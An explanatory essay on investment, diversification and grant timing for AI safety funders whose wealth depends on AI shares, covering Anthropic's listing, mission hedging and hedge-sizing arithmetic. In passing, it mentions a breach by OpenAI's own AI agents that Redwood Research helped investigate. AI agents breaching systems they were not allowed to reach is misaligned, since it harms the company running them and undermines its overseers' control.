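# How AI safety funders with AI-linked wealth can invest, diversify and time their grants

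## The three decisions an AI-linked funder faces

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Donors pay for much of it, and several of the largest hold a good part of their wealth in AI companies. An *AI-linked funder* is a donor or foundation whose wealth rises and falls with the value of those companies. The money for its grants comes from the industry whose risks the grants are meant to reduce. When AI shares rise, the funder can give more. If they rise because AI is advancing faster than expected, the need for safety work may have grown too.

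The best-known AI-linked funder is Coefficient Giving, which Cari Tuna formed with her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in the AI company Anthropic. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to AI safety, global health and other causes, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also backed Anthropic early and spends the proceeds of AI investments on AI safety. Anthropic's seven co-founders and some of its roughly 5,300 employees are newer funders of this kind. Charities also depend on AI-linked wealth. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives the example of Redwood Research, which helped investigate a breach by OpenAI's own AI agents and runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny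 of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. That is an overstatement for Coefficient Giving, whose founders were rich from Facebook before Anthropic existed, but it applies to the money that charities now hope to get from Anthropic's staff.

A hypothetical foundation has $800 million in AI shares and $200 million in government bonds, and gives $80 million a year to AI safety groups. After a good year for AI shares, one trustee argues that prices look too high to last and that the foundation should give everything away while it still has the money. This one proposal involves three separate decisions.

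### Holding, selling and giving

*What to hold* is the choice of a target portfolio. The trustees might decide that AI shares should make up 80% of it, or 40%, or none. *How fast to sell* is the choice of how quickly to move from today's portfolio to that target, which depends on taxes, legal limits on sales and the effect of a large sale on the price. Two foundations can agree on 40% and still disagree about whether to get there in a month or in three years. *How fast to give* depends on how much good a dollar does this year compared with a dollar in 2030, and on how much money the charities can use well at once.

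Of the three decisions, people most often confuse selling and giving. A foundation that sells shares can hold the proceeds in bonds instead of giving them away immediately. On 4 December 2026, two-year US government bonds yielded 4.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). If a foundation sold $400 million of AI shares and bought those bonds, it would earn about $19 million a year in interest while it decided which grants to make.

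A donor can also give shares without selling them first. If the recipient keeps the shares, the AI exposure passes to the recipient. Pollard recounts that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit last year so that they would not profit from it personally. The transfer determined who would benefit from the shares, but did not by itself sell them or pay for any research.

So the trustee's worry about high prices is a reason to sell, but it is a reason to give faster only if a dollar given now does more good than the same dollar given later with interest. At 4.8%, the $80 million for this year's grants would grow to nearly $84 million by next year. Waiting is better if that $84 million would do more good next year than $80 million would this year, and the trustee can't determine that from a view about AI share prices alone.

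The confusion is understandable, because a foundation that never discusses its investments sells only what it needs for its grants, so the pace of giving sets the pace of selling by default. The invented foundation would sell $80 million of AI shares a year. If share prices stood still and the bond interest stayed invested at 4.8%, after five years it would own $400 million in AI shares and about $253 million in bonds, and AI would still make up about 61% of its wealth. The decisions are also linked because money already granted can't be lost in a crash, so giving quickly does reduce the foundation's exposure. But it is a drastic way to do so if later grants would do more good.

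### Anthropic's listing and the fall in AI shares

These questions became more pressing on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. The offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion. *AISN #86* put the money raised at more than $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The final total was about $93.5 billion at $83 a share, including extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy (Anthropic, 2026).

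Almost none of the cash from the offering went to people who might donate it. Existing owners sold about 24 million of the 1,127 million shares, for roughly $2 billion, and the company received the proceeds from the rest. The listing gave Anthropic's founders and staff a public price for their shares, but many employees cannot sell or donate most of them until spring.

The charities are hoping for money from two pledges. Anthropic plans to commit 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the offering valuation, to a new Public Benefit Fund. Gamboa (2026) explained in *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits*, published before the listing, that shareholders would still have to approve the fund afterwards, and that it could pay nonprofits or give money directly to people whom AI has harmed. The seven co-founders also say they will give away 80% of their own equity, worth $112 billion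 at the offering price. It is unclear how much of either sum will reach AI safety, and Pollard found charities in global health and animal welfare preparing for the same money.

The shares went public in the middle of a sell-off. They closed their first day at $97.17, about 40 times the company's annual sales per share, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Shares Plunge Over 9% After Record IPO Debut* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Shares Tank After Huge IPO As the Nasdaq Erases 2026 Gains* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq index fell more than 3% the next day and lost all its gains for 2026. On 4 December, after reports that OpenAI's revenue was running nearly 20% below its internal target, the Nasdaq dropped another 2.37% to 24,187, and shares in the software and cloud company Oracle fell to their lowest price in more than three years.

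Anthropic's shares initially fell with other AI stocks, then diverged from them. They dropped to $73.85 in the week after the listing, well below the offering price, but closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). By 3 December they were at $121.04, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026). On 4 December they gained more than 4% and set another record while other AI shares fell, according to trend.at's *US-Börsen mit deutlichen Abschlägen am Freitag* (2026). That implies a latest price of about $126, roughly 50% above the offering price.

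These swings are large for a donor. The co-founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the offering price, about $100 billion at the low and about $170 billion on 4 December. The last two values were less than two weeks apart.

### Risk in small numbers

A few ideas from finance let us discuss such swings precisely. The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and are not forecasts.

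Suppose that each year AI shares are equally likely to gain 50% or lose 30%. Their *expected return* is the average of the two outcomes, 10%. Their *volatility*, the standard deviation of yearly returns, is 40 percentage points, since each outcome is 40 points from the average. Bonds return a guaranteed 5%.

Over two years, the shares turn $100 into $121 on average, while the bonds turn it into $110.25. The shares' average is higher because of a one-in-four chance of two good years, which would leave $225. In the other three cases, the funder ends up with less than the bonds would have paid, since one gain and one loss leave $105 in either order, and two losses leave even less. A foundation that plans its grants around the expected return is therefore more likely than not to fall short.

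*Correlation* measures how closely two returns move together, on a scale from −1 (always in opposite directions) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (in lockstep). It determines how much a funder gains from *diversification*, which means spreading wealth over assets that do not all fall together. For equal amounts in n shares, each with a volatility of 40% and each pair with the same correlation ρ, the volatility of the whole is

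40% × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

This comes to about 13% for ten uncorrelated shares and about 36% for ten shares with a correlation of 0.8, and adding a thousand more such shares would hardly lower the second figure. A foundation that swaps shares in one AI company for shares in ten therefore has nearly the same risk as before.

On 4 December, for example, AMD fell 8.02%, Broadcom 7.82% and Nvidia 7.81%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) and Xinhua. The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reported that most US stocks outside technology were up around midday, so investors in the wider market had some protection that investors in only the three chipmakers lacked. One day is weak evidence for a correlation, and Anthropic rose in the same session, which shows that AI shares do not always move together.

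Buying an index fund does not always remove a donor's exposure to AI, either. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100, a technology-heavy index, on 21 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). A donor who sells Anthropic shares and buys a fund that tracks that index will still own a little Anthropic stock and a good deal of Nvidia.

The usual reason for a charity to mind volatility, even if it cares only about the total good it does, is *diminishing returns*. Funders pick the best grants first, so each further dollar given in the same period does less good than the one before. Losing $50 million therefore reduces the good a funder does by more than gaining $50 million would increase it. *Risk aversion* measures how quickly returns diminish. At a risk aversion of 0, the next dollar does the same amount of good however much the funder has already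 given. At 1, doubling the year's giving halves the good that the next dollar does, and at 2 it cuts that good to a quarter.

Suppose a coin toss leaves the foundation with a grant budget of either $50 million or $150 million, an average of $100 million. With a risk aversion of 1, the toss does only as much good as a guaranteed budget of $87 million, and with a risk aversion of 2, only as much as $75 million. Risk aversion here reflects how quickly the returns to the charities' work diminish. If they diminish that quickly, even a trustee who is comfortable with risk should choose a guaranteed $90 million over the toss.

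The same calculation works for the whole $1 billion, assuming the foundation's giving rises and falls in proportion to its wealth. The table below shows how much the foundation could have after one year, in millions of dollars, with the rest of the money in bonds. The last two columns give the certain sum that would do as much good as the gamble.

| Starting share in AI | AI shares gain 50% | AI shares lose 30% | Average | Certain equivalent, risk aversion 1 | Certain equivalent, risk aversion 2 |
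|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,500 | 700 | 1,100 | 1,025 | 955 |
| 80% | 1,410 | 770 | 1,090 | 1,042 | 996 |
| 40% | 1,230 | 910 | 1,070 | 1,058 | 1,046 |
| 0% | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,050 |

If the foundation cared only about the average outcome, it would put everything into AI. With a risk aversion of 1, the 40% portfolio is the best of the four. With a risk aversion of 2, the best of the four is the one with no AI shares, even though AI shares have twice the expected return of bonds. Holding 20% in AI would be slightly better than that, with a certain equivalent of $1,054 million. The foundation's present portfolio, with 80% in AI, is not the best in any column.

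All of this arithmetic assumes that a dollar of grants is equally useful whether AI shares have soared or crashed, which an AI-linked funder has particular reason to doubt. If AI shares soar mainly when AI is advancing dangerously fast, a dollar may do much more good in the years when the foundation is rich, which strengthens the case for holding the shares. The case is weaker if the best chance to do good comes in a slump, when other donors have run short.

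### Three strategies

The proposals for funders in this position come down to three.

- *Keep AI shares as a hedge.* This is *mission hedging*: holding assets that gain value in the worlds where the funder's cause gets worse and money for it does more good. The foundation accepts a poorer future if AI progress stalls, in return for a richer one if it speeds up.
- *Diversify.* The foundation sells most of its AI shares and buys assets that do not fall with them, so that a crash in one industry cannot wipe out its grant budget.
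- *Front-load the grants.* The foundation gives a larger share of its money in the early years than an even schedule would, while valuations are high and, on this view, while grants can still influence how AI develops.

Hedging and diversifying are competing choices about what the foundation should hold. Front-loading is a choice about how fast it should give, so the trustees could combine it with either, though large early grants require selling some assets to raise cash. For example, a foundation could double its grants next year and keep every remaining dollar in AI shares, or sell all its AI shares tomorrow and give at the same pace as before.

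## The mission-hedging argument and the premise it rests on

The argument for keeping AI shares comes from work on the older question of whether charities that fight smoking or climate change should own shares in tobacco and oil companies. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, a US Federal Reserve Board working paper, Roth Tran (2017) compared the two usual policies. Some foundations divest, refusing to own companies they object to. Others keep a "firewall" between investments and grants, so their money managers seek the best return for the risk and ignore the mission. Roth Tran proposed instead owning more of the objectionable company than an ordinary investor would, and named this policy mission hedging. *American Economic Review: Insights* later published the work as Roth Tran (2019).

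Mission hedging resembles insurance. *Mission insurance* (2019), an American Economic Association article that draws on an interview with Roth Tran, gives the example of an anti-smoking foundation that buys shares in a tobacco company. If the company gets advertising laws weakened, its share price rises and the foundation has more money to fight back. If the company goes out of business, the foundation loses money it no longer needs.

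### The foundation's problem

Roth Tran's model has a single round. A foundation starts with an endowment a₀ and wants to reduce some bad activity, such as smoking. It chooses what share of its money to put into each asset. Then an event outside its control changes both the level of the bad activity, which becomes b₁, and the value of the endowment, which becomes a₁. The foundation spends all of a₁ on its programme, which reduces the bad activity to b₂. Its utility rises as b₂ falls, and it chooses the portfolio with the highest expected utility.

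The argument depends on how the usefulness of money changes with the size of the problem. Roth Tran assumes that U_A, the extra utility that one more dollar would bring after the event, is higher when b₁ is higher, and describes two ways this can happen. First, the damage can accelerate as the problem grows. A species that loses the first part of its habitat suffers little, but losing the last part is a disaster, so protecting an acre matters more when few acres remain. Second, a programme's benefit can grow in proportion to the problem. An advertising campaign that persuades 1% of smokers to quit helps 10,000 people in a country with a million smokers, and 20,000 people in a country with two million, for the same money.

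A foundation has no reason to hedge if neither is true of it. For example, if each dollar clears one bag of litter and every bag does the same harm, a dollar does as much good in a year with a lot of litter as in a year with little.

Now suppose the foundation moves a little money from asset k to asset j, with returns r_k and r_j. Its expected utility changes at the rate

a₀ × ( E[U_A] × E[r_j − r_k] + Cov(U_A, r_j − r_k) ),

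where E stands for the average over all possible outcomes. The first term is the difference in expected return, valued at the average usefulness of a dollar. The second is a *covariance*, which is positive when two quantities tend to be above their averages at the same time. Here it is positive if asset j does better than asset k in the situations where the foundation most needs money.

To show why this leads the foundation to hold more of the company than other investors do, Roth Tran splits each asset's return into a part that follows the whole market and a part specific to the company. The market part can matter to a charity. One that retrains unemployed workers needs money most in a recession, so it should hold less of whatever falls with the market, while one that protects open land from developers may need money most in a boom. Ordinary investors diversify away the company-specific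 part because, in the standard theory, it adds risk without adding expected return. But an anti-smoking foundation wants the company-specific risk of tobacco stocks, because a change in smoking rates moves tobacco profits and hardly affects the rest of the economy.

The result supports adding to the holdings in an ordinary portfolio, but it doesn't specify how much to add. An AI-linked funder, however, usually starts with a far larger share of AI companies than an ordinary investor would choose. If the argument works for AI, such a funder should keep some of that excess, but it may still have to sell most of it.

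### Which funders the argument fits

Roth Tran's fuller version of the model adds three possible drawbacks of owning an objectionable company. Other people may stop donating to the foundation, the investment may help the company do more harm, and the trustees may hate owning it. The evidence on the first two suggests that they are often small. In 2011, 64% of US private foundations received no donations. On the second, Roth Tran cites a model in which environmentally minded investors must account for at least 20% of all investment in a polluting firm before their refusal to hold it makes the firm clean up. That model concerns shares bought from other investors, whereas a charity founder who invests directly in a young AI company, as Moskovitz and Tallinn did with Anthropic, is funding its work.

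Roth Tran concludes that foundations should decide case by case. In the AEA interview, she accepts that a university may have good reason to divest from oil, because its mission doesn't depend closely on the climate. She also allows that a founder whose parents died of lung cancer may find tobacco shares too distasteful to consider.

A foundation that funds only AI safety is close to the kind she has in mind. Coefficient Giving is a less clear case because it also funds global health, so it can spend the money on other causes if AI safety work becomes less urgent.

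### Expected impact and covariance

The same reasoning applies to any cause in which a dollar does more good when things get worse. Suppose a climate donor has a $1 million endowment and gives away each year's profits. Warming will be either mild (1°C) or severe (4°C), with equal probability. Oil shares would earn $10,000 in the mild case and $60,000 in the severe one, while a diversified portfolio would earn $50,000 in both. The donor measures results in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. Each $1,000 of grants buys 10 QALYs if warming is mild and 100 if it is severe.

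With oil shares, the donor buys 6,000 QALYs if warming is severe and 100 if it isn't, an average of 3,050. With the diversified portfolio, the donor buys 5,000 or 500, an average of 2,750. The oil shares do about 11% more good, although they earn 30% less on average. But the example assumes that a dollar does ten times as much good under severe warming. If it did only four times as much, the two portfolios would do equal good, and below that the diversified one would do more.

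The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let W be the money that the funder will have to give away, and V the impact per dollar at that time. The total good is W × V. The covariance of W and V is, by definition, the average of (W − E[W]) × (V − E[V]), which multiplies out to E[W × V] − E[W] × E[V]. Rearranged, this is

expected impact = expected wealth × expected impact per dollar + covariance of wealth and impact per dollar.

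A funder who looks for the highest return, and separately for the best grants, takes care of the first product and neglects the covariance.

A hypothetical funder has $100 million and faces two equally likely futures, a fast-AI world and a slow-AI world. AI shares would turn the money into $180 million in the fast world and $40 million in the slow one. A diversified fund would turn it into $110 million in both. Expected wealth is $110 million either way, so any difference in expected impact comes from the covariance. The last two columns of the table give expected impact in millions of units of good.

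| Investment | Wealth in fast-AI world ($m) | Wealth in slow-AI world ($m) | Impact if a dollar does 3 units in the fast world, 1 in the slow | Impact if a dollar does 1 unit in the fast world, 3 in the slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | 180 | 40 | 290 | 150 |
| Diversified fund | 110 | 110 | 220 | 220 |

The 290 is the average of 180 × 3 and 40 × 1, which equals the product of the two averages, 110 × 2, plus a covariance of 70. When the 3 and the 1 change places, the covariance becomes −70 and the average falls to 150. The share values are the same in both columns, so a funder could forecast AI share prices perfectly and still not know whether to own them.

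*When to diversify?*, an essay on investing for charitable donors published after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, expresses the covariance as a yearly return. This *mission-correlated return* is the correlation between the investment's return and impact per dollar, multiplied by the volatility of the return and by the volatility of impact per dollar relative to its average. In the first case above, these are 1, 70% and 50%, which gives 35%. The AI shares are expected to earn 10%, and paying out more when each dollar has more impact adds the equivalent of another 35%, so they do as much good as a safe asset that returned 45%.

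Real figures will be much lower. The correlation is 1 only because the example has two worlds, and *When to diversify?* assumes about 0.3 for AI shares. That change alone reduces the 35% to 10.5%. The essay itself claims that mission-correlated returns could exceed 1% a year for certain investments, which is enough to influence a portfolio but far below the table's figures.

The table also treats impact per dollar as independent of how much the funder gives. That is reasonable for a small donor, but a large one runs into diminishing returns. With a risk aversion of 1, it is not enough for money to be slightly more useful in the fast world. At equal levels of giving, a dollar would have to do just over twice as much good there before a funder with everything in AI shares did better than one with everything in the fund. (At that ratio a mixture would beat both. The formula for the size of a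 hedge takes the funder's risk aversion into account.)

A funder who is willing to support other causes also has less reason to hedge. Suppose that global health grants do 2 units of good per dollar in either world. In the slow world, the funder would then give to global health instead of AI safety, which does only 1 unit per dollar there. The AI shares would do 310 units of good and the fund 275, so the advantage of the shares falls from 70 units to 35.

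### Three models of what a safety dollar does

Mission hedging thus assumes that a dollar does more good if AI progress is fast. This doesn't follow from fast AI being more dangerous, because a bigger problem can also be harder to influence, or can attract more money from other people. Three simple models of AI safety funding show how much this assumption depends on the details.

Under the assumption most favourable to hedging, the *linear* one, the good a dollar does rises in proportion to AI progress. One reason to expect something like this is that research resembles drawing ideas from an urn. Researchers try the most promising ideas first, and any draw might produce the one that makes advanced AI safe. Paying for a draw now changes little if AI takes a long time to arrive, because someone else would probably have drawn the same idea later. It matters more if AI arrives soon, because there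 may be no time for a later draw.

Say other researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding the idea on their own. With 20 years to go, there is a 12% chance that they don't find it in time. With five years to go, the chance is 59%. A grant that produces the idea today is therefore almost five times as valuable in the five-year case, close to the fourfold difference we would see if its value were strictly proportional to the speed of progress. The calculation assumes that people can still put the idea to use within five years. If it took six years to develop and build into AI systems, the grant would be valuable only in the 20-year case.

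Safety may not come by degrees, and an *all-or-nothing* model represents this possibility. In this model, AI powerful enough to transform the world arrives after an unknown amount of AI progress. The outcome is good if enough safety research has been done by then and disastrous otherwise, but nobody knows how much is enough. An extra dollar matters only if it brings the research up to the required amount, so its value depends on how likely that amount is to be just above what the field would have done anyway.

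This can favour either a slow-AI world or a fast one. Suppose the amount of research needed is normally distributed around a best guess of 100 units, with a standard deviation of 20. If the field would complete 100 units in the slow world and only 40 in the fast one, a dollar is about 90 times as likely to be decisive in the slow world. If it would complete 160 in the slow world and 100 in the fast one, the ratio is the same but favours the fast world. A funder using this model would need more precise estimates than anyone has of how much research safety takes and how much of it other people will do. Most people who work on AI safety also don't think of research this way. They tend to believe that the next piece of research is worth more when less has been done.

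In the last model, *compound until AGI*, the funder's wealth earns interest until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Each dollar spent has some chance of solving the safety problem, but that chance shrinks as total spending rises. At 5% a year, a dollar becomes $1.63 if AGI is 10 years away and $2.65 if it is 20 years away. Today's dollar grows more over the longer wait, but so do all the funder's other dollars, so each dollar does less good at the end.

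At a risk aversion of 1, the two effects cancel exactly, and today's dollar is worth the same whenever AGI arrives. At 1.5, it does about 28% more good in the 10-year case than in the 20-year case, while below 1 it does more good in the 20-year case. So this model gives even a fairly cautious funder only a weak reason to hedge. The difference is far smaller than the threefold one in the table, and the benefit of an ordinary portfolio with a better balance of return and risk would easily outweigh it. The model's weakness is that it leaves out the urn, so a year of delay gives the funder's money time to grow, but nobody else does safety research in the meantime.

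The linear model seems closest of the three to how research works, as long as grants have time to take effect. But a funder who adopts it has assumed the premise of mission hedging, and still needs an independent reason to believe that premise.

### Why money might do more good if AI is fast

There are two such reasons besides the shortage of later chances. The first is that the danger may be greater, and safety work may remove a roughly constant share of it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between improving its systems, making them safe and serving its customers. Under the main assumptions, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a dangerous world. The same budget cuts it from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous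 world, so the reduction is more than twice as large in the more dangerous one (24 percentage points against 11).

This is the same argument as in the anti-smoking example, with catastrophe in place of smoking. It supports hedging only indirectly, because Gan varies how dangerous AI is at full speed rather than how fast it would otherwise advance, and because a company's computing power differs from a donor's grant. A funder can use the result if they believe that faster AI progress is more dangerous and that grants work in a similar way to computing power, but not if they think the danger depends mostly on who builds AI or on how hard the technical problem turns out to be.

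The other reason is that money may soon buy AI labour. In Forethought's 2026 podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*, researchers Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why spending charitable money on AI labour could be valuable during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. A safety group that receives $10 million today has to find and train researchers before it can use most of the money. If AI systems can do the research, the group can buy more of it within days. If AI progresses quickly, that option will be available sooner, and at a time when the results may matter most.

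This works only if donors can trust AI systems to do AI safety research and can afford enough computing power, which AI companies will be bidding for with much more money. Still, it seems the most important reason to save money for a fast-AI world, because it also answers the usual complaint that safety work is short of people, not funds.

### Why it might do less

A good deal of evidence supports that complaint. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and that together they will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. That would average at least $17 million each. Peter Favaloro, who makes grants for technical AI safety research at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote that a lack of grantmakers had held back the organisation's spending in this area. When his team looked for opportunities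 it was missing, it was also surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding.

Money can relieve such shortages by paying for training, recruitment and new organisations, but this takes years, which funders will have only if AI develops slowly. If it develops quickly, a funder whose AI shares have just tripled might have a lot of money and the same 60 people to spend it. Unless AI labour can replace those people, each extra dollar would do little.

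Other donors add to the problem because many of them own the same shares. A New York Times article excerpted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, put the expected value of Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic in the billions. A small AI-linked funder therefore gets rich at the same time as much larger ones.

Safety spending may also come too late. Gan's numbers allow a rough check of when this would start to matter. If we treat the risk as a hazard that builds up over time, the safety budget removes a little under half of that hazard in both of Gan's results. If it removed the same proportion in a world where catastrophe is 99% likely, the chance would fall only to about 91%. That 8-point reduction is smaller than the one in the world that started at 25%. Under this assumption, a safety budget reduces the chance of catastrophe most when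 that chance starts at about 75%.

Speed probably works in the same way. Money does the most good when AI is fast enough that few later chances remain, but slow enough for grants to produce something people can use. AI shares may keep rising with the speed of progress well past that point. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out very fast, fast or slow, and $100 million of AI shares becomes $190 million, $100 million or $40 million respectively. If a dollar does 1, 3 and 1 units of good in those worlds, the shares do about 177 million units on average, while a diversified fund that ends at $110 million in every world does about 183 million. The premise is true between the slow and fast worlds, but the hedge still does less good than the diversified fund because it pays out most in the very fast world, where the money comes too late to help as much.

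On balance, safety money probably does more good in moderately fast worlds than in slow ones. The urn argument is sound for grants that can produce results quickly, and AI labour would make more such grants possible. But nobody has measured the difference. The table's factor of three would require short timelines, work that money can buy quickly, and other donors not funding that work first. A funder who doubts any of these should use a factor much closer to one.

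### What a dollar does after an AI crash

A mission hedge leaves the funder poor when AI shares do badly, on the theory that it will not need the money then. Chen (2026) considers the possibility of an AI crash in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, a set of questions written for an October strategy summit, with comments from about five people who know the field. Chen defines a crash as a drastic fall, for example of 80%, in the value or revenue of Anthropic, OpenAI and the other leading AI companies within two years. One commenter, who is generally optimistic about these companies, reported a 10% estimate from the AI model Claude and said their own guess would be higher if anything.

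Another commenter wondered whether a crash would be fine for safety funding, because "funding is worth much less in that world". This is the mission-hedging argument, and it is plausible if the crash happens because AI progress has stalled. Chen agrees that such a world would probably be further from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without much human help. Researchers would have more time, and grants that looked urgent could wait.

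But share prices follow expected profits, which can collapse while the technology keeps advancing. AI companies might compete so hard that none of them earns much, or customers might switch to cheap open models. Chen mentions the possibility that a government shuts down Anthropic in favour of another company's system. AI shares fell on 4 December after news about OpenAI's revenue, which shows little about what its models can do. After a crash of this kind, the danger from AI would remain, but funders who relied on AI shares would have little money to address it.

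Even in a genuine slowdown, there might still be many good uses for money. If donors who own AI shares all cut their grants together, safety groups will lose staff whom they cannot easily replace when progress picks up again. AI companies would also have less political influence after a crash, which might give campaigners their best chance to win binding rules. But legislators may lose interest in regulating an industry that seems to have failed. Since the opportunity may not come, and a campaign for new laws costs much less than a large research programme, a funder could prepare for it with a modest reserve.

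The two-world example can show how much these possibilities matter if the fast world keeps its probability of one half and the other half is split equally between a stall and a crash in which AI keeps advancing. AI shares end at $40 million in both the stall and the crash. A dollar does 1 unit of good in the stall. If it does 3 in the crash, as in the fast world, the AI shares do 310 million units of good on average and the fund does 275 million, so the shares' advantage is half what it was. If a dollar does 5 units in the crash, because most other donors have run out of money, the two investments tie at 330 million.

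In this example, the hedge works only if a dollar does more good on average when AI shares are up than when they are down. The commenter is right about a stall, but a funder who sees a serious chance of the other kind of crash needs some money outside AI.

### When mission leveraging follows instead

If a dollar does more good when the cause is going well, the covariance term leads to *mission leveraging*: holding assets that gain value in those worlds. *When to diversify?* gives the example of a hypothetical donor who is enthusiastic about space travel and funds work on governing it. If the rocket company SpaceX succeeds, the donor is pleased, and there is more activity in space for good rules to improve. If the link is as strong as the essay assumes, the donor might reasonably keep more than half of the portfolio in SpaceX.

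Whether good conditions make an extra dollar more useful can depend on the funder's risk aversion, by the same algebra as in the compounding model. Suppose good conditions double what every dollar achieves. The next dollar then achieves twice as much, but the earlier dollars have too, so the work that remains is less valuable. If risk aversion is below 1, the first effect is larger and the funder should leverage, while if it is above 1, the second effect is larger and the funder should hedge.

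An AI safety funder has reason to leverage if it thinks success is possible only when AI progress is slow. In the all-or-nothing model, this means the field would fall hopelessly short in a fast-AI world but come close in a slow one. Such a funder wants more money if AI disappoints, so it should hold *fewer* AI shares than an ordinary investor, and perhaps some assets that gain when AI shares fall. The table shows this case in the column where a dollar does 3 units of good in the slow world and AI shares give 150 against the fund's 220.

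Some funders might also keep AI shares as mission leverage. In the Forethought episode, MacAskill and Taylor discuss how donors could spend money after the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A donor who expects the best opportunities to come then, after a safe transition, wants to be rich if AI succeeds and goes well. That donor and a mission hedger could own the same portfolio, but they should react differently to evidence that fast AI progress is more dangerous than people had thought. The hedger might have reason to hold more AI shares, and the other donor would have reason to sell.

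## Choosing a hedge and deciding its size

If safety money does more good when AI advances quickly, Roth Tran's result supports owning more AI shares than an ordinary investor would, but the extra holding could be 1% of the funder's wealth or 50%. To find the amount, the funder picks a measure of AI progress and looks for an asset that rises when progress speeds up. The funder then calculates the holding from estimates of how much the measure and the asset each fluctuate and how closely they move together.

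### The sizing formula

The calculation divides the funder's investments into two parts. The *main portfolio* is whatever the funder would own if it had no mission and cared only about risk and return. The *hedge* moves with AI progress but has no correlation with the main portfolio. A funder could build something close to it by buying AI shares and selling the same value of a fund that owns the whole market. The best size for the hedge, as a share of wealth, is

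hedge weight = correlation × volatility of AI progress ÷ (risk aversion × volatility of the hedge).

The correlation is between the hedge's return and the growth of AI progress. If it is 0.3, AI progress has a volatility of 13.7%, risk aversion is 1.5 and the hedge has a volatility of 25%, the hedge's size is 0.0411 ÷ 0.375, or about 11% of wealth.

A higher correlation makes the hedge more likely to pay off when the funder needs it, and more volatile progress gives the funder more to insure against. A more risk-averse funder holds less, because the hedge also carries risk. If the hedge is twice as volatile, half as much of it gives the same protection. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

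| Change from the example | Hedge weight |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 7% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 18% |
| AI progress volatility of 4.3% | 3% |
| AI progress volatility of 20% | 16% |
| Risk aversion of 1 | 16% |
| Risk aversion of 2 | 8% |
| Hedge volatility of 40% | 7% |
| Hedge volatility of 60% | 5% |

A hedge protects against surprises in the speed of AI progress, so the expected speed is not an input to its size. A funder who is certain that AI will transform the world in 2030 can plan its grants around that date and has nothing to hedge.

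The formula assumes that the hedge earns nothing on average beyond the interest on cash. It also assumes that impact per dollar rises in proportion to AI progress. If impact per dollar rose only with the square root of progress, the weight would be half as large. The formula also assumes that returns follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which understates the chance of a crash.

The 11% is in addition to the AI shares already in the main portfolio. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion in a diversified fund, and AI companies make up 30% of the fund. The foundation then holds $300 million of AI shares through the fund. If it sells $110 million of the fund, it loses $33 million of those shares, and if it spends the proceeds on AI shares, it ends with $377 million of them. The hypothetical foundation with $800 million in AI shares would have to sell more than half of them to reach that level.

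Too large a hedge does harm. The mission-correlated return in the example is 0.3 × 25% × 13.7%, or about 1% a year on each dollar in the hedge, while the harm from the added risk grows with the square of the holding. At the best size, the net benefit equals a guaranteed extra return of about 0.06% a year on the foundation's whole wealth, or roughly $560,000 on $1 billion. At 22% of wealth, the added risk cancels the benefit. By this measure, a foundation with 80% of its money in AI shares and the rest in the diversified fund has a hedge of 80%. With $1 billion, it would be better off with no hedge, by the equivalent of about $22 million a year.

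### Estimates from 2022

The 13.7% and 0.3 estimates date from 2022, when AI earned little money, so they had to rely on proxies for AI progress. One proxy was the yearly revenue growth of a typical US industry, which had a volatility of 17.6% between 1973 and 2013, or 19.9% after subtracting overall market growth. Another was AI systems' yearly improvement on dozens of tests, from chess to image recognition, which had a volatility of 15.4% between 1985 and 2019.

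The last substitute came from Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public. If forecasters expect AGI in 20 years, progress is covering one-twentieth of the distance each year, and this fraction changes with the forecast. The fraction's volatility was 4.3% over time, while the spread between individual forecasters was 8.9%. The three kinds of measure average about 13.7%. Revenue had the most data but was the least relevant to AI safety, and the forecasts were the reverse. Another method, based on the growing size of AI models, gave estimates from 7% to 51%, depending on how quickly performance improves with size.

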